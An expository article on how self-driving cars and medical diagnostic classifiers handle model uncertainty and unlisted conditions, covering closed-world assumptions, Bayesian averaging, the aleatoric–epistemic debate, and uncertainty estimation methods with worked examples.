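# Acting under model uncertainty and unknown unknowns in self-driving cars and diagnostic systems

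## Closed worlds, open worlds and what a model leaves out

Systems that drive cars or read medical images make predictions and decisions using a model, an internal description of the world that is learned from data or written by hand. The system can use probabilities to express uncertainty about things the model describes, but it cannot assign a probability to something the model leaves out. Research on model uncertainty deals mainly with the uncertainty a system can express, while research on open worlds deals mainly with what the model omits.

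A skin-cancer classifier shows the difference. Such a program takes a photograph of a lesion and computes a score for each diagnosis on a fixed list of, say, eight. A function called softmax then turns the scores s₁ to s₈ into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₈))

The eight probabilities always sum to one, and they depend only on the differences between scores. If one score exceeds each of the other seven by 5, its diagnosis gets a probability of about 95%, whether the scores are 5 and 0 or −10 and −15. If the program is given a photograph of psoriasis, which is not on its list, it will still divide the full 100% among eight wrong diagnoses.

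Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, tested how algorithms handle conditions outside their list of diagnoses. In a public competition in 2019, teams trained algorithms on 25,331 images of eight conditions and then classified 8,238 test images, some of which showed other conditions, mainly scars and benign inflammatory disease. The organisers had warned the teams about this and provided a ninth answer, "not trained". On average, the top 25 algorithms gave that answer for 11% of the unlisted images, about what random choice among the nine answers would give, and classified 47% of them as malignant. Basal cell carcinoma was the most common wrong answer, probably because it is pink, like most scars and rashes. The best-performing team had trained on extra pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts, yet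 the top algorithm flagged only 1.6% of the unlisted images. Dermatologists also struggled with these images, getting 26% right, against 6% for the algorithms, though the algorithms did better in most of the listed categories.

### The closed-world assumption

A classifier with only eight outputs relies on the closed-world assumption that everything the system will meet is among the possibilities its model lists. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model trained on cats and dogs, which implicitly assumes that no other classes exist. In an open world, the system will also meet things outside the list. Adding an "other" label does not make an open world closed, because there is no limit to the number of unlisted classes and no training set can sample them all.

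Logicians use the same words a little differently, as Xu (2025) points out in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*. The closed-world assumption treats any statement missing from a knowledge base as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown unless it can be derived using the rules. If a patient's record mentions no penicillin allergy, the closed-world assumption implies that the patient has none, while under the open-world assumption it is unknown whether the patient has one. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests language models on this distinction.

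Researchers also often test in a closed world. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a later classifier built for the same eight conditions. Its developers removed the 2,047 images of unlisted conditions, about a quarter of the total, from the competition's test set and measured accuracy on the remaining 6,191. This allows a fair comparison of classifiers on the eight conditions, but it doesn't show a clinic how the program would handle patients with unlisted conditions.

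### Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and confident errors

A known unknown is something the model represents but is uncertain about, such as whether a given mole is a melanoma. An unknown unknown is an aspect of the world that the model does not represent. Thomas Dietterich defined the terms this way in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

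*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses "unknown unknown" differently, for cases where a model is wrong with high confidence. It calls cases where the model is wrong with low confidence "known unknowns". Its example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes in those pictures, so the classifier may rely on it and label a white dog a cat with high confidence. "Confident error" is a clearer name for this kind of mistake, and it leaves "unknown unknown" free for Dietterich's meaning.

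A confident error and a missing category can each occur without the other. Dogs were on the classifier's list, and its inputs included nose shape and whiskers, which would have identified the white dog. It didn't learn to use them because the training data didn't require it. A rash that is missing from a skin classifier's list, on the other hand, may get eight middling probabilities, which a doctor would rightly read as doubt. A rule that sends low-confidence cases to a person would catch that rash but miss the white dog.

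### Why no model is complete

Dietterich argues that designers cannot deal with all this by listing everything, and draws on two problems from early research on programs that reason about actions in formal logic. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition that must hold for an action to succeed. To start a car, a driver needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts. There must also be no potato in the tailpipe, an example that Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, credits to the AI pioneer John McCarthy.

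Checking the tailpipe does not help much, because somebody could clog it while the driver walks round to the door. So drivers assume the pipe is clear, and logicians built formal systems that reason the same way. These systems treat unlikely obstacles as absent by default and drop that assumption when evidence of one appears. This works for obstacles that somebody has thought of. But sometimes an engine will not start even after the driver has ruled out every obstacle on the list. Thielscher calls such a failure "miraculous", and his system can record it but cannot explain it.

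The ramification problem concerns the indirect consequences of actions. Putting a potato in the tailpipe, for example, also stops exhaust from getting out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* gives more everyday examples. A person who walks into a room also brings their shirt into it, and opening one lock of a two-lock suitcase opens the suitcase only if the other lock is already open. Logicians can write rules for each of these cases, but Dietterich makes the stronger claim that nobody can enumerate all the consequences of an action. That seems hard to deny for a car in traffic, where a sudden stop affects the driver behind, whoever is behind that driver, and perhaps a cyclist who was about to pull out.

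Learning from data does not avoid this problem. Xu's argument is about language models but applies to any learner. A finite set of past cases cannot guarantee right answers on future ones, because several generalisations fit the same cases and the learner may have picked the wrong one. This does not imply that the world is chaotic, since no learner could adapt to a chaotic world. Complete models are still possible for small, fixed domains, as when a chess program has a complete model of the rules of chess.

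A complete model of an open setting would also be a bad bargain. Dietterich sums up the theory of machine learning in a rough proportion:

error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size

By this rule, a model ten times as complex needs about ten times the data to reach the same error rate. A skin classifier that covered every mark a person can have would need examples of each, but few photographs exist of the rarest conditions. Developers of foundation models, which are trained on very broad data before being adapted to a task, have in effect met this requirement by using all the data they can find. In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) accepts that such models can represent nearly everything their designers know about, but warns that what they learn may be unreliable. The models still leave out any disease that nobody has yet seen.

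### Three periods of AI research

Dietterich divides the history of AI by the kind of uncertainty researchers took on. From 1958 to 1984, the period of the known knowns, they worked on theorem proving, checkers, chess, and planning in toy worlds of blocks that the program could observe completely. Any uncertainty about the best move remained only because the program had not finished computing.

Around 1980 researchers turned to problems such as medical diagnosis, in which a program has to infer a hidden disease from symptoms and laboratory tests. This began the period of the known unknowns, which Dietterich thought was still going on in 2017. Judea Pearl and others made probability theory practical for such problems. The designer defines a joint probability distribution over the uncertain variables, and the program then conditions on whatever it observes. The designer therefore has to name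 the variables beforehand. McCarthy had a related complaint about expert systems, programs meant to embody a specialist's knowledge. He called them "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limitations.

In the third period, that of unknown unknowns, AI systems must act robustly when they meet phenomena that nobody modelled. When Dietterich announced this period, it was more a research programme than a record of results. In 2024 he said that detecting new disturbances to a system and compensating for them was still done only by humans.

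Eric Horvitz raised the problem with the same society eight years before Dietterich's address. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World* (2008), he asked how computational agents could do well when their sensing, reasoning and representation are unavoidably incomplete. He broadened "open world" beyond its meaning in logic to cover any models and machinery that allow for this incompleteness.

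### Kinds of uncertainty and limits of use

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the case itself, and more training data would not remove it. Valdenegro-Toro notes that lidar, the laser sensor that many driverless cars use to measure distance, is noisier for far objects than for near ones. In medicine, a patient's symptoms may fit two diseases equally well. A better sensor or a further test might resolve the uncertainty in either case.

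Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data could reduce it. It tends to be high where examples are scarce. Valdenegro-Toro shows this for KITTI, a collection of recordings from a car, where predictions are more uncertain for the kinds of object with fewer training samples. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports the same imbalance in the skin competition, where ordinary moles made up more than half of the training images and rare classes such as vascular lesions had fewer than 300 each. Valdenegro-Toro also counts misspecification, where none of the candidate models is true, as model uncertainty. It is better to keep the two apart, because more data helps a system choose among its candidate models but doesn't add new ones.

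Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those in its training data. It occurs, for example, when a car trained on recordings from dry streets drives in snow. In medicine, Combalia and colleagues compared the best algorithm's results on images from two hospitals. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates across the categories, was 82.0% on images from Vienna, which an earlier benchmark had used, and 58.8% on images from Barcelona, which the researchers had chosen to resemble everyday practice. Both hospitals had also supplied training images, so part of the drop must be due to harder images rather than unfamiliar ones.

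Engineers usually deal with an open world by restricting a system to part of it. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is approved to operate. For a car, these are certain streets, speeds and weather; for a skin classifier, perhaps adult patients and photographs taken through a dermatoscope, the magnifying lens that dermatologists use. According to Dietterich, designers then list the known hazards inside the domain, put a margin of safety around each, and look for the best way of operating within those margins. He calls the result "robust yet fragile". It copes well with every hazard on the list, but optimising for cost or weight pushes the design close to its limits, where a small change in conditions can cause a failure that nobody had listed. Restricting the domain also can't exclude every unforeseen hazard, because anything can enter an approved street.

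### Where a system can fail

Failures can arise in three places, and each calls for a different repair. First, the model may lack a category for something it needs to recognise. Dietterich's examples are COVID-19, for a chest X-ray classifier that predates the disease, and the Onewheel, a motorised one-wheeled board, for a driverless car. Once somebody notices the gap, it is fairly simple to repair by collecting examples of the new category and retraining the model.

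A system can also fail to recognise something that is in its model. Every algorithm in the skin competition had melanoma on its list, but Combalia and colleagues found that the top 25 identified 71% of pigmented melanomas and only 46% of those without pigment. On the road, an unfamiliar kind of obstruction may hide most of a pedestrian. For such cases, Dietterich suggests adding sensors that can see past the obstruction, or improving the uncertainty estimates so that the car drives more cautiously when its view is poor.

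A system can also recognise something correctly and still take the wrong action. Suppose a car must keep at least two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way. The car detected the person, measured more than two metres and recorded no problem, but in Dietterich's analysis it would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stood still. Similarly, a diagnostic program might correctly identify a melanoma but book the patient a routine appointment in six months. Both faults lie in how the system chooses an action, so more pictures of pedestrians or melanomas would not fix them.

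The boundaries are not always clear in practice. A Onewheel rider can reasonably be labeled a "pedestrian", but if the car then predicts walking pace, its estimate of the rider's next position will be wrong.

Acting is harder than predicting, because a classifier can output "unknown" and leave the decision to a doctor, while a car moving in traffic has to brake, swerve or carry on before anyone can identify what it has encountered. Each of those actions has its own risks.

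## How Bayesian methods represent doubt about a model

The skin classifier in the previous section computed its eight probabilities from a single set of learned numbers. Another set might have fitted the training images just as well and given different probabilities for the same photograph, but the output would not have shown this. Bayesian methods keep many candidate models, give each a probability, and combine their predictions.

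### From prior to posterior

Engineers testing an obstacle detector might not know its true success rate, w. Every value of w between 0 and 1 is a candidate model of the detector. The prior, p(w), gives each candidate a probability before the engineers see any data, and a uniform prior treats all rates as equally plausible. The likelihood, p(D|w), is the probability of the observed data D if candidate w is true. If the detector is right in 98 of 100 independent trials, the likelihood is w⁹⁸(1 − w)², which is almost 170 times as large at w = 0.98 as at w = 0.90.

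Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The result is the posterior p(w|D), the probability of each candidate given the data. The denominator is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. When more trials come in, the old posterior becomes the new prior.

With a uniform prior on a detector's true success rate and s successes in n trials, the posterior has mean m = (s + 1)/(n + 2) and standard deviation √(m(1 − m)/(n + 3)). Two detectors might both score 98% in testing, the first with 98 successes in 100 trials and the second with 9,800 in 10,000. The posterior for the first has mean 0.971 and standard deviation about 0.017, while the posterior for the second has mean 0.980 and standard deviation about 0.0014. This leaves an 11% chance that the first detector's true rate is below 95%, and practically no chance of that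 for the second. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) equates a less concentrated posterior with greater model uncertainty.

### Averaging over models or trusting the best one

In a neural network, w stands for all the learned weights. To predict an output y for a new input x, a Bayesian system averages the predictions of all the candidates, weighting each by its posterior probability:

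p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

The usual alternative is to find the single best-fitting w and use only its prediction. For the detector with 100 trials, the best-fitting rate is 0.98, which implies a 2% chance of a miss on the next trial, while averaging gives 2.9%. The relative gap is wider for two misses in a row. The best-fitting rate gives a 0.04% chance, while averaging gives 0.11%, because a first miss is evidence that the detector is worse than it looked. For the detector with 10,000 trials, the two methods give almost the same answers.

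The difference is greatest when data are scarce. After three successes in three trials, the best-fitting rate is 100%, which rules out misses, while the average is 80%. That 80% depends heavily on the uniform prior, under which a detector that is right 10% of the time is as plausible as one that is right 90% of the time. Engineers who had tested similar detectors would choose a better-informed prior and get a higher figure.

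Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large neural network. Engineers approximate it with a sample of networks, for instance by training several separately (an ensemble) or by randomly switching off parts of one network (dropout).

### Different structures and different places

Candidates can also differ in structure. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) separates uncertainty about which type of model to fit from uncertainty about how well the fitted model approximates the best one of that type. Bayesian model averaging covers both. It first gives each structure M_k a posterior probability, then averages the structures' predictions:

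p(M_k|D) ∝ p(M_k) ∫ p(D|w,M_k) p(w|M_k) dw

p(y|x,D) = Σ_k p(y|x,D,M_k) p(M_k|D)

Suppose the first detector's 100 trials were half by day and half by night, and both misses came at night. One structure has a single success rate for all conditions, and the other has separate rates for day and night. With equal prior weights and uniform priors on the rates, the single-rate structure has a posterior probability of 86%. The two-rate structure fits the results better, but it spreads its prior over many pairs of rates that fit badly, and the integral includes those pairs too. The predicted miss rate at night is 2.9% under the single-rate structure and 5.8% under the two-rate structure. The average weighted by posterior probability is 3.3%, so the less likely structure still has some influence. If the same pattern held over 10,000 trials, with 200 misses at night and none by day, the two-rate structure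 would have nearly all the posterior probability.

Hierarchical models apply Bayes' rule at two levels. A diagnostic program may be more accurate in some hospitals than in others, as the gap between Vienna and Barcelona in the skin competition suggests. Separate estimates would be unreliable for small hospitals, while a single estimate would hide the differences. A hierarchical model assumes that the hospitals' accuracies come from a common distribution, whose parameters are also unknown and have their own prior. Suppose this distribution, estimated from many hospitals' data, is a beta distribution with parameters 45 and 5, which has a mean of 90% and carries as much weight as 50 cases. If the program gets its first ten cases right at a small hospital, the estimate there is 92% rather than 100%. At a hospital where it got 990 of 1,000 right, the estimate is 98.6%, close to the hospital's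 own 99%. For a hospital that has never used the program, the estimate is 90%, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. More cases from the other hospitals would not narrow that spread, because it reflects real differences between hospitals.

### Splitting the total uncertainty

An average prediction of 50% can mean that every candidate model gives 50%, or that the candidates disagree. To tell these apart, researchers use entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a prediction in bits:

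H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

For a yes/no question, entropy is 1 bit at 50% and zero when the answer is certain. Suppose two equally weighted models estimate the probability that a pedestrian will step into the road. If both give 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Learning which model is true would not reduce it, so none of it is model uncertainty. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit. But each model on its own has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so learning which one is true would remove about 0.92 bits, which is the model uncertainty.

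The general formula is:

H[p(y|x,D)] = E_{p(w|D)}[ H[p(y|x,w)] ] + I(y; w|x,D)

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the model, which is how much learning the true model would reduce uncertainty about the answer, on average. Researchers interpret the first term on the right as aleatoric uncertainty and the last as model uncertainty.

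| Model A | Model B | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Model uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

If a car has to act immediately, it should take the same action in the first two rows, because the expected loss from any action depends only on the average prediction. The difference matters when the car can slow down and look again, or when its developers are deciding what data to collect.

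*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces the formula to Ash's 1965 work on information theory, and its use for separating the two kinds of uncertainty to Depeweg and colleagues (2018). This split is now standard. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) cite a driving study in which the mutual-information term helped predict accidents, and medical work that used the split to find inherently ambiguous cases.

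### Passing uncertainty through a car

A driverless car usually makes decisions in stages. Perception software identifies and locates objects, prediction software estimates where they will move, and planning software chooses the car's path. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) argued that each stage should accept probabilities from the one before and pass probabilities on. The paper argued that making each stage accurate on its own is not enough, because a small error in one can have serious effects in later stages. Its example was the first fatal crash of an assisted driving system, in which the perception software mistook the side of a trailer for sky and the error carried through to planning.

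In their main example, which is hypothetical, a car approaches an intersection where an oncoming car is about to turn across its path. The perception software detects the oncoming car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. If the perception software passes on only this best guess, the prediction software has no information that suggests a turn, and the car drives on into a collision. If it also passes on its uncertainty, the prediction software can calculate the probability that the oncoming car will block the way, and the planner can slow the car down.

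An invented example shows how the error grows. Suppose the perception software gives a 30% probability that a car's indicator is flashing, and that a car turns 90% of the time when its indicator is flashing and 2% of the time when it is not. If the perception stage passes on only "not flashing", the prediction stage calculates a 2% chance of a turn. If the prediction stage then passes on only "going straight", the planner receives no warning. If each stage passes on its probabilities instead, the chance of a turn is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 28%, which is high enough to justify braking. This helps only if the perception stage gives the flashing indicator a substantial probability. If it had given 0.1%, the calculated chance of a turn would have been 2.1%, and passing on the probabilities would have made almost no difference.

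McAllister and colleagues recommended Bayesian deep learning, meaning neural networks with probability distributions over their weights or outputs, for every stage of a self-driving car's software. However, they knew of no prediction software that accounted for uncertainty in its inputs. The perception stage could pass samples from its distribution to the prediction stage, but this is hard to do fast enough in a moving car. Approximations to the posterior can also understate uncertainty, and nobody knew how such errors would add up over several stages.

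Passing every possibility on to the planner can also make a car too cautious. When the car predicts three to ten seconds ahead, the possible positions of other road users may cover the entire road, leaving no safe path. McAllister and colleagues blamed this partly on treating prediction and planning separately, since other drivers respond to what the car does. They suggested predicting other drivers' movements jointly with the car's choices. They also noted that a planner that only minimised the probability of a collision would never move the car.

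### The dispute over the two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers agree on the algebra of the split but not on what its terms measure. Wimmer and colleagues compared two states of belief about a yes/no question. In the first, the posterior is divided equally between a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0 and a model that gives it a probability of 1. In the second, the posterior is uniform over all probabilities from 0 to 1, which statisticians often use to represent complete ignorance. The mutual information is 1 bit in the first case and only about 0.28 bits in the second. Wimmer and colleagues think it should be lower in the first case, because there the data have already ruled out all but two models.

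Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that the term measures how far the models' predictions lie from their average, and that a wide spread of models need not produce a large disagreement. They treat Wimmer and colleagues' requirements as constraints on modelling choices rather than rules that every measure must obey. Disagreement seems the more useful quantity for a system deciding whether to look again, because a single observation would settle the question in the first case but leave most of the doubt in the second. Disagreement is a poor guide, though, to how much a system has learned.

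Some researchers use variance instead of entropy. If p is a model's probability for a given class and p̄ is its average across models, the total variance p̄(1 − p̄) equals the average of p(1 − p) plus the variance of p across models, which represents model uncertainty. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this version because it avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues found. It fixes some of them, but it still gives the two-model belief a higher model uncertainty (0.25) than the uniform one (0.083).

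A second objection is to the idea that more data reduces model uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out. So the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) raises a similar problem for chatbots, which can ask the user a follow-up question. The same problem applies to a diagnostic program that can order a blood test.

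The choice of model also affects how uncertain its predictions are. Alamri and colleagues trained small neural networks on 20,000 examples of an artificial problem whose true noise level they knew. Predictions from networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the noise justified, and more data would not have changed this. Under the usual definitions, the excess would count as noise in the data, but it disappeared when the researchers used wider networks.

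Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the standard formula for model uncertainty, mutual information, can contradict the standard definition, which is uncertainty that more data would reduce. In the proof's example, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, every label equals the same hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The mutual information between a label in the second region and the hidden bit is 1 bit, so the formula counts all the uncertainty about that label as model uncertainty. But no amount of data from the first region reduces this uncertainty, while a single label from the second region removes it. Young therefore divides model uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

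The hospital that has never used the diagnostic program is a milder case of the same problem, as is a car whose developers find high model uncertainty on snowy roads and respond by recording more miles in dry weather. A little overlap helps only if the dataset is large enough. In a noisy version of Young's example, if one training case in a thousand comes from the second region, the system needs on the order of a thousand cases before it learns much about that region. In *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando also call for a third category, for uncertainty about the domain.

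In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further and propose replacing the split between the two. They argue that researchers use these terms for several different things, including a model's uncertainty, the expected effect of more data on it, the model's accuracy and the noise in the data. They also show that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that the estimate can be poor. For example, before any trials of the detector, with a uniform prior on its success rate, the total uncertainty about the next result is 1 bit. The mutual information is 0.28 bits, which is the reduction from unlimited trials averaged over the prior. If the true success rate is 0.98, unlimited trials would actually reduce the uncertainty by 0.86 bits, to 0.14 bits, and if it is 0.5, they would not reduce it at all.

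Bickford Smith and colleagues start instead from a decision and a loss function, which scores how bad each possible mistake would be. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, given the system's current beliefs. This definition gives the variance if the loss is the squared error of a numerical estimate, and the entropy if the loss is the logarithmic penalty for a probability forecast. The reducible part is the expected fall in that loss under a stated plan for collecting data. This approach suits a car or a clinic, where some mistakes do far more harm than others, although the losses can be hard to specify and the effect of future data still has to be estimated.

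In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may hardly differ. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post that covers much of the same ground as Kirchhof and colleagues, reports rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates across twelve methods. The aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic estimates, which are meant for that task. A high "epistemic" score from such a method is therefore weak evidence that more data would help.

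Defenders of the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty blame particular formulas, not the distinction itself. As Alamri and colleagues report, Sale and colleagues argued in 2026 that uncertainty is reducible or irreducible relative to a stated setup, which specifies whether the data, the measurements or the type of model may change. The two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest. Young accepts that "reducible by some data" would rescue the definition if researchers specify which data, and Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms if authors define them each time. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) offers a practical defence, conceding that mutual information has drawbacks but keeping it because it has worked well for detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs, and for choosing which cases to label. Bickford Smith and colleagues also found that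 it beat total entropy at choosing cases. They suggest that this is because it tracks what the next label would teach the model, even when it misestimates what the model would learn in the long run.

Neither side claims that a low score makes a prediction trustworthy. In the last row of the table, both models give 0.99, so the model uncertainty is zero even if the answer is wrong. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) restricts epistemic uncertainty to quantities "inside the frame" of the analysis. For example, averaging over skin classifiers that all choose from the same eight diagnoses does not add a ninth, such as psoriasis.

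## Estimating model uncertainty in neural networks

The obstacle detector in the previous section had one unknown, its success rate, so a computer could find the posterior by trying a thousand values between 0 and 1. A neural network has too many weights for this. With a million weights, trying two values for each gives 2^1,000,000 combinations, a number with about 301,000 digits, and computing the likelihood of each combination takes a full run through the training data. Bayes' rule requires the average of all these likelihoods, p(D). There is no algebraic shortcut for computing this average because the network's layers are nonlinear.

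The posterior over a large network's weights has many separate peaks. Some are duplicates, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. Others are different solutions that fit the training data about equally well but make different predictions on new inputs.

Markov chain Monte Carlo comes closest to the true posterior. It moves through the space of weights in small steps, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and would be exact if it could run forever. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* reports that researchers ran a thorough version in 2021 and found that approximations that need less computation often gave substantially different results. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues,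 2019) used the method for a simulated car that steered from a camera image of only 64 by 48 pixels. Even with such a small image, it applied the method only to the last four layers and kept the earlier ones fixed.

### Dropout and ensembles

During training, dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's hidden units at each step, which makes the network less dependent on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off afterwards. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input through the network T times, and average the results:

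p̄(y|x) = (1/T) Σ_t p(y|x,w_t)

Here w_t is the set of weights left after the t-th random removal. The disagreement among the T predictions is the estimate of model uncertainty. A network that already has dropout layers needs no retraining or extra storage, but each prediction takes T times the computation.

The thinned networks all come from one set of trained weights, so they resemble each other and stay near a single peak of the posterior. Dropout therefore tends to underestimate model uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. How much the networks disagree also depends on the dropout rate, which developers often choose for other reasons. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) describes dropout as generally less well calibrated than ensembles and Laplace-based methods.

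A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the plain average of theirs. The networks usually settle on different peaks of the posterior, so their disagreement includes differences that dropout misses. Five networks need five times the training, storage and computation of one. An ensemble is also at best a rough sample of the posterior, because training finds good fits and the average counts them all equally.

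The networks in an ensemble can still all give the same wrong answer. For instance, all five may learn to rely on colour and classify the white dog from the first section as a cat.

Several methods reduce the computing resources an ensemble needs by letting its members share weights. A sub-ensemble, for instance, shares the early layers and trains only the last ones separately. Sharing tends to make the members more alike, and in BatchEnsemble, a popular design, they were almost identical. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still calls full ensembles the standard to beat, but notes that their advantage shrinks when the single networks have been properly calibrated.

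### Laplace approximation and variational inference

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. It then replaces the posterior with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on those values:

p(w|D) ≈ N(ŵ, H⁻¹)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss (including any penalty from the prior) at the best-fitting weights ŵ. A sharply curved loss gives a narrow Gaussian.

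The Gaussian approximation can be inaccurate, as it is for the detector with 98 successes in 100 trials. The curvature at 0.98 is about 5,100, which gives a standard deviation of 0.014, compared with 0.017 for the true posterior. Under the Gaussian, the probability that the success rate is below 95% is 1.6%, compared with 11% under the true posterior, and the probability that it is above 100% is 8%. With 10,000 trials the approximation is very good. A large network is more like the 100-trial case, because the data barely constrain many of its weights.

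For a million weights, H would have a trillion entries, so engineers simplify the matrix or restrict it to the last layer. If the last layer of a skin classifier connects 512 features to eight diagnoses, it has 4,096 weights and H has about 17 million entries, which is manageable. Engineers can apply the method to a finished network without retraining it. However, the last-layer version treats the features as certain. If the earlier layers turn a scar and a basal cell carcinoma into the same 512 numbers, the last layer cannot distinguish them.

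Variational inference also replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w), usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, but it learns the means and widths during training by maximising

E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises departures from the prior. Maximising the whole expression is equivalent to minimising KL(q ‖ p(w|D)), the divergence from q to the true posterior. The method stores two numbers per weight instead of one and needs several passes for each prediction.

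This divergence heavily penalises q for covering regions where the posterior is close to zero, but hardly penalises it for leaving out a peak. If the posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks, a q that matches one exactly has a divergence of only 1 bit. A single wide Gaussian that covers both also covers the empty space between them, and its divergence grows as the peaks move apart. Variational inference therefore usually settles on one peak and understates the uncertainty. Large networks are also hard to train this way.

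### Single-pass methods

Evidential networks estimate uncertainty in a single pass. Instead of a probability for each of C classes, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k, which is zero or more. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

α_k = e_k + 1,  S = Σ_k α_k,  p_k = α_k / S,  u = C / S

The quantity u is the uncertainty due to lack of evidence. With no evidence for any of eight diagnoses, each gets a probability of 12.5% and u is 1. With 72 units of evidence for melanoma alone, melanoma gets 91% and u is 0.1. If the 72 units are split equally between melanoma and an ordinary mole, each gets 46%, but u is still 0.1. In principle, this distinguishes an ambiguous lesion from an unfamiliar one with almost no extra computation.

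Critics reply that the training data do not determine u. Each training image has a correct label but no correct amount of evidence. For a yes/no question, Dirichlet distributions with α = (1, 1) and α = (100, 100) both predict 50%, so a loss that depends only on the prediction is the same for both, although u is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites a 2022 demonstration that evidential models with different epistemic uncertainty can reach identical training losses.

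Practical loss functions add further terms. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) uses a loss function for street scenes that includes the term p(1 − p)/(S + 1), which always shrinks as the evidence grows, and a separate penalty on evidence for wrong classes. Developers choose the weight of that penalty, which partly determines the reported uncertainty. Evidential networks can also be overconfident on inputs far from the training data, unless developers add examples of such inputs or a model of how common each input is.

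Other single-pass methods measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. For example, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) constrains each layer to keep distant inputs far apart, and replaces the last layer with one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. According to the survey, SNGP matches ensembles on some benchmarks, but unlike an ensemble it represents only one solution. The results of such methods can also vary with the architecture and training.

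### Calibration

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if stated confidence agrees with the frequency of being right. Of all the lesions that a program classifies with 90% confidence, it should get 90% right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort N predictions into groups B_s by confidence and compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ_s (|B_s| / N) · |acc(B_s) − conf(B_s)|

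Suppose a skin classifier makes 100 predictions:

| Cases | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 44 | 88% | 7 points | 3.5 |
| 30 | 75% | 21 | 70% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 20 | 55% | 12 | 60% | 5 points | 1.0 |

The ECE is 6 percentage points, but it does not show that the classifier is overconfident in the first two groups and underconfident in the third. It also depends on how testers choose the groups, especially when the test set is small.

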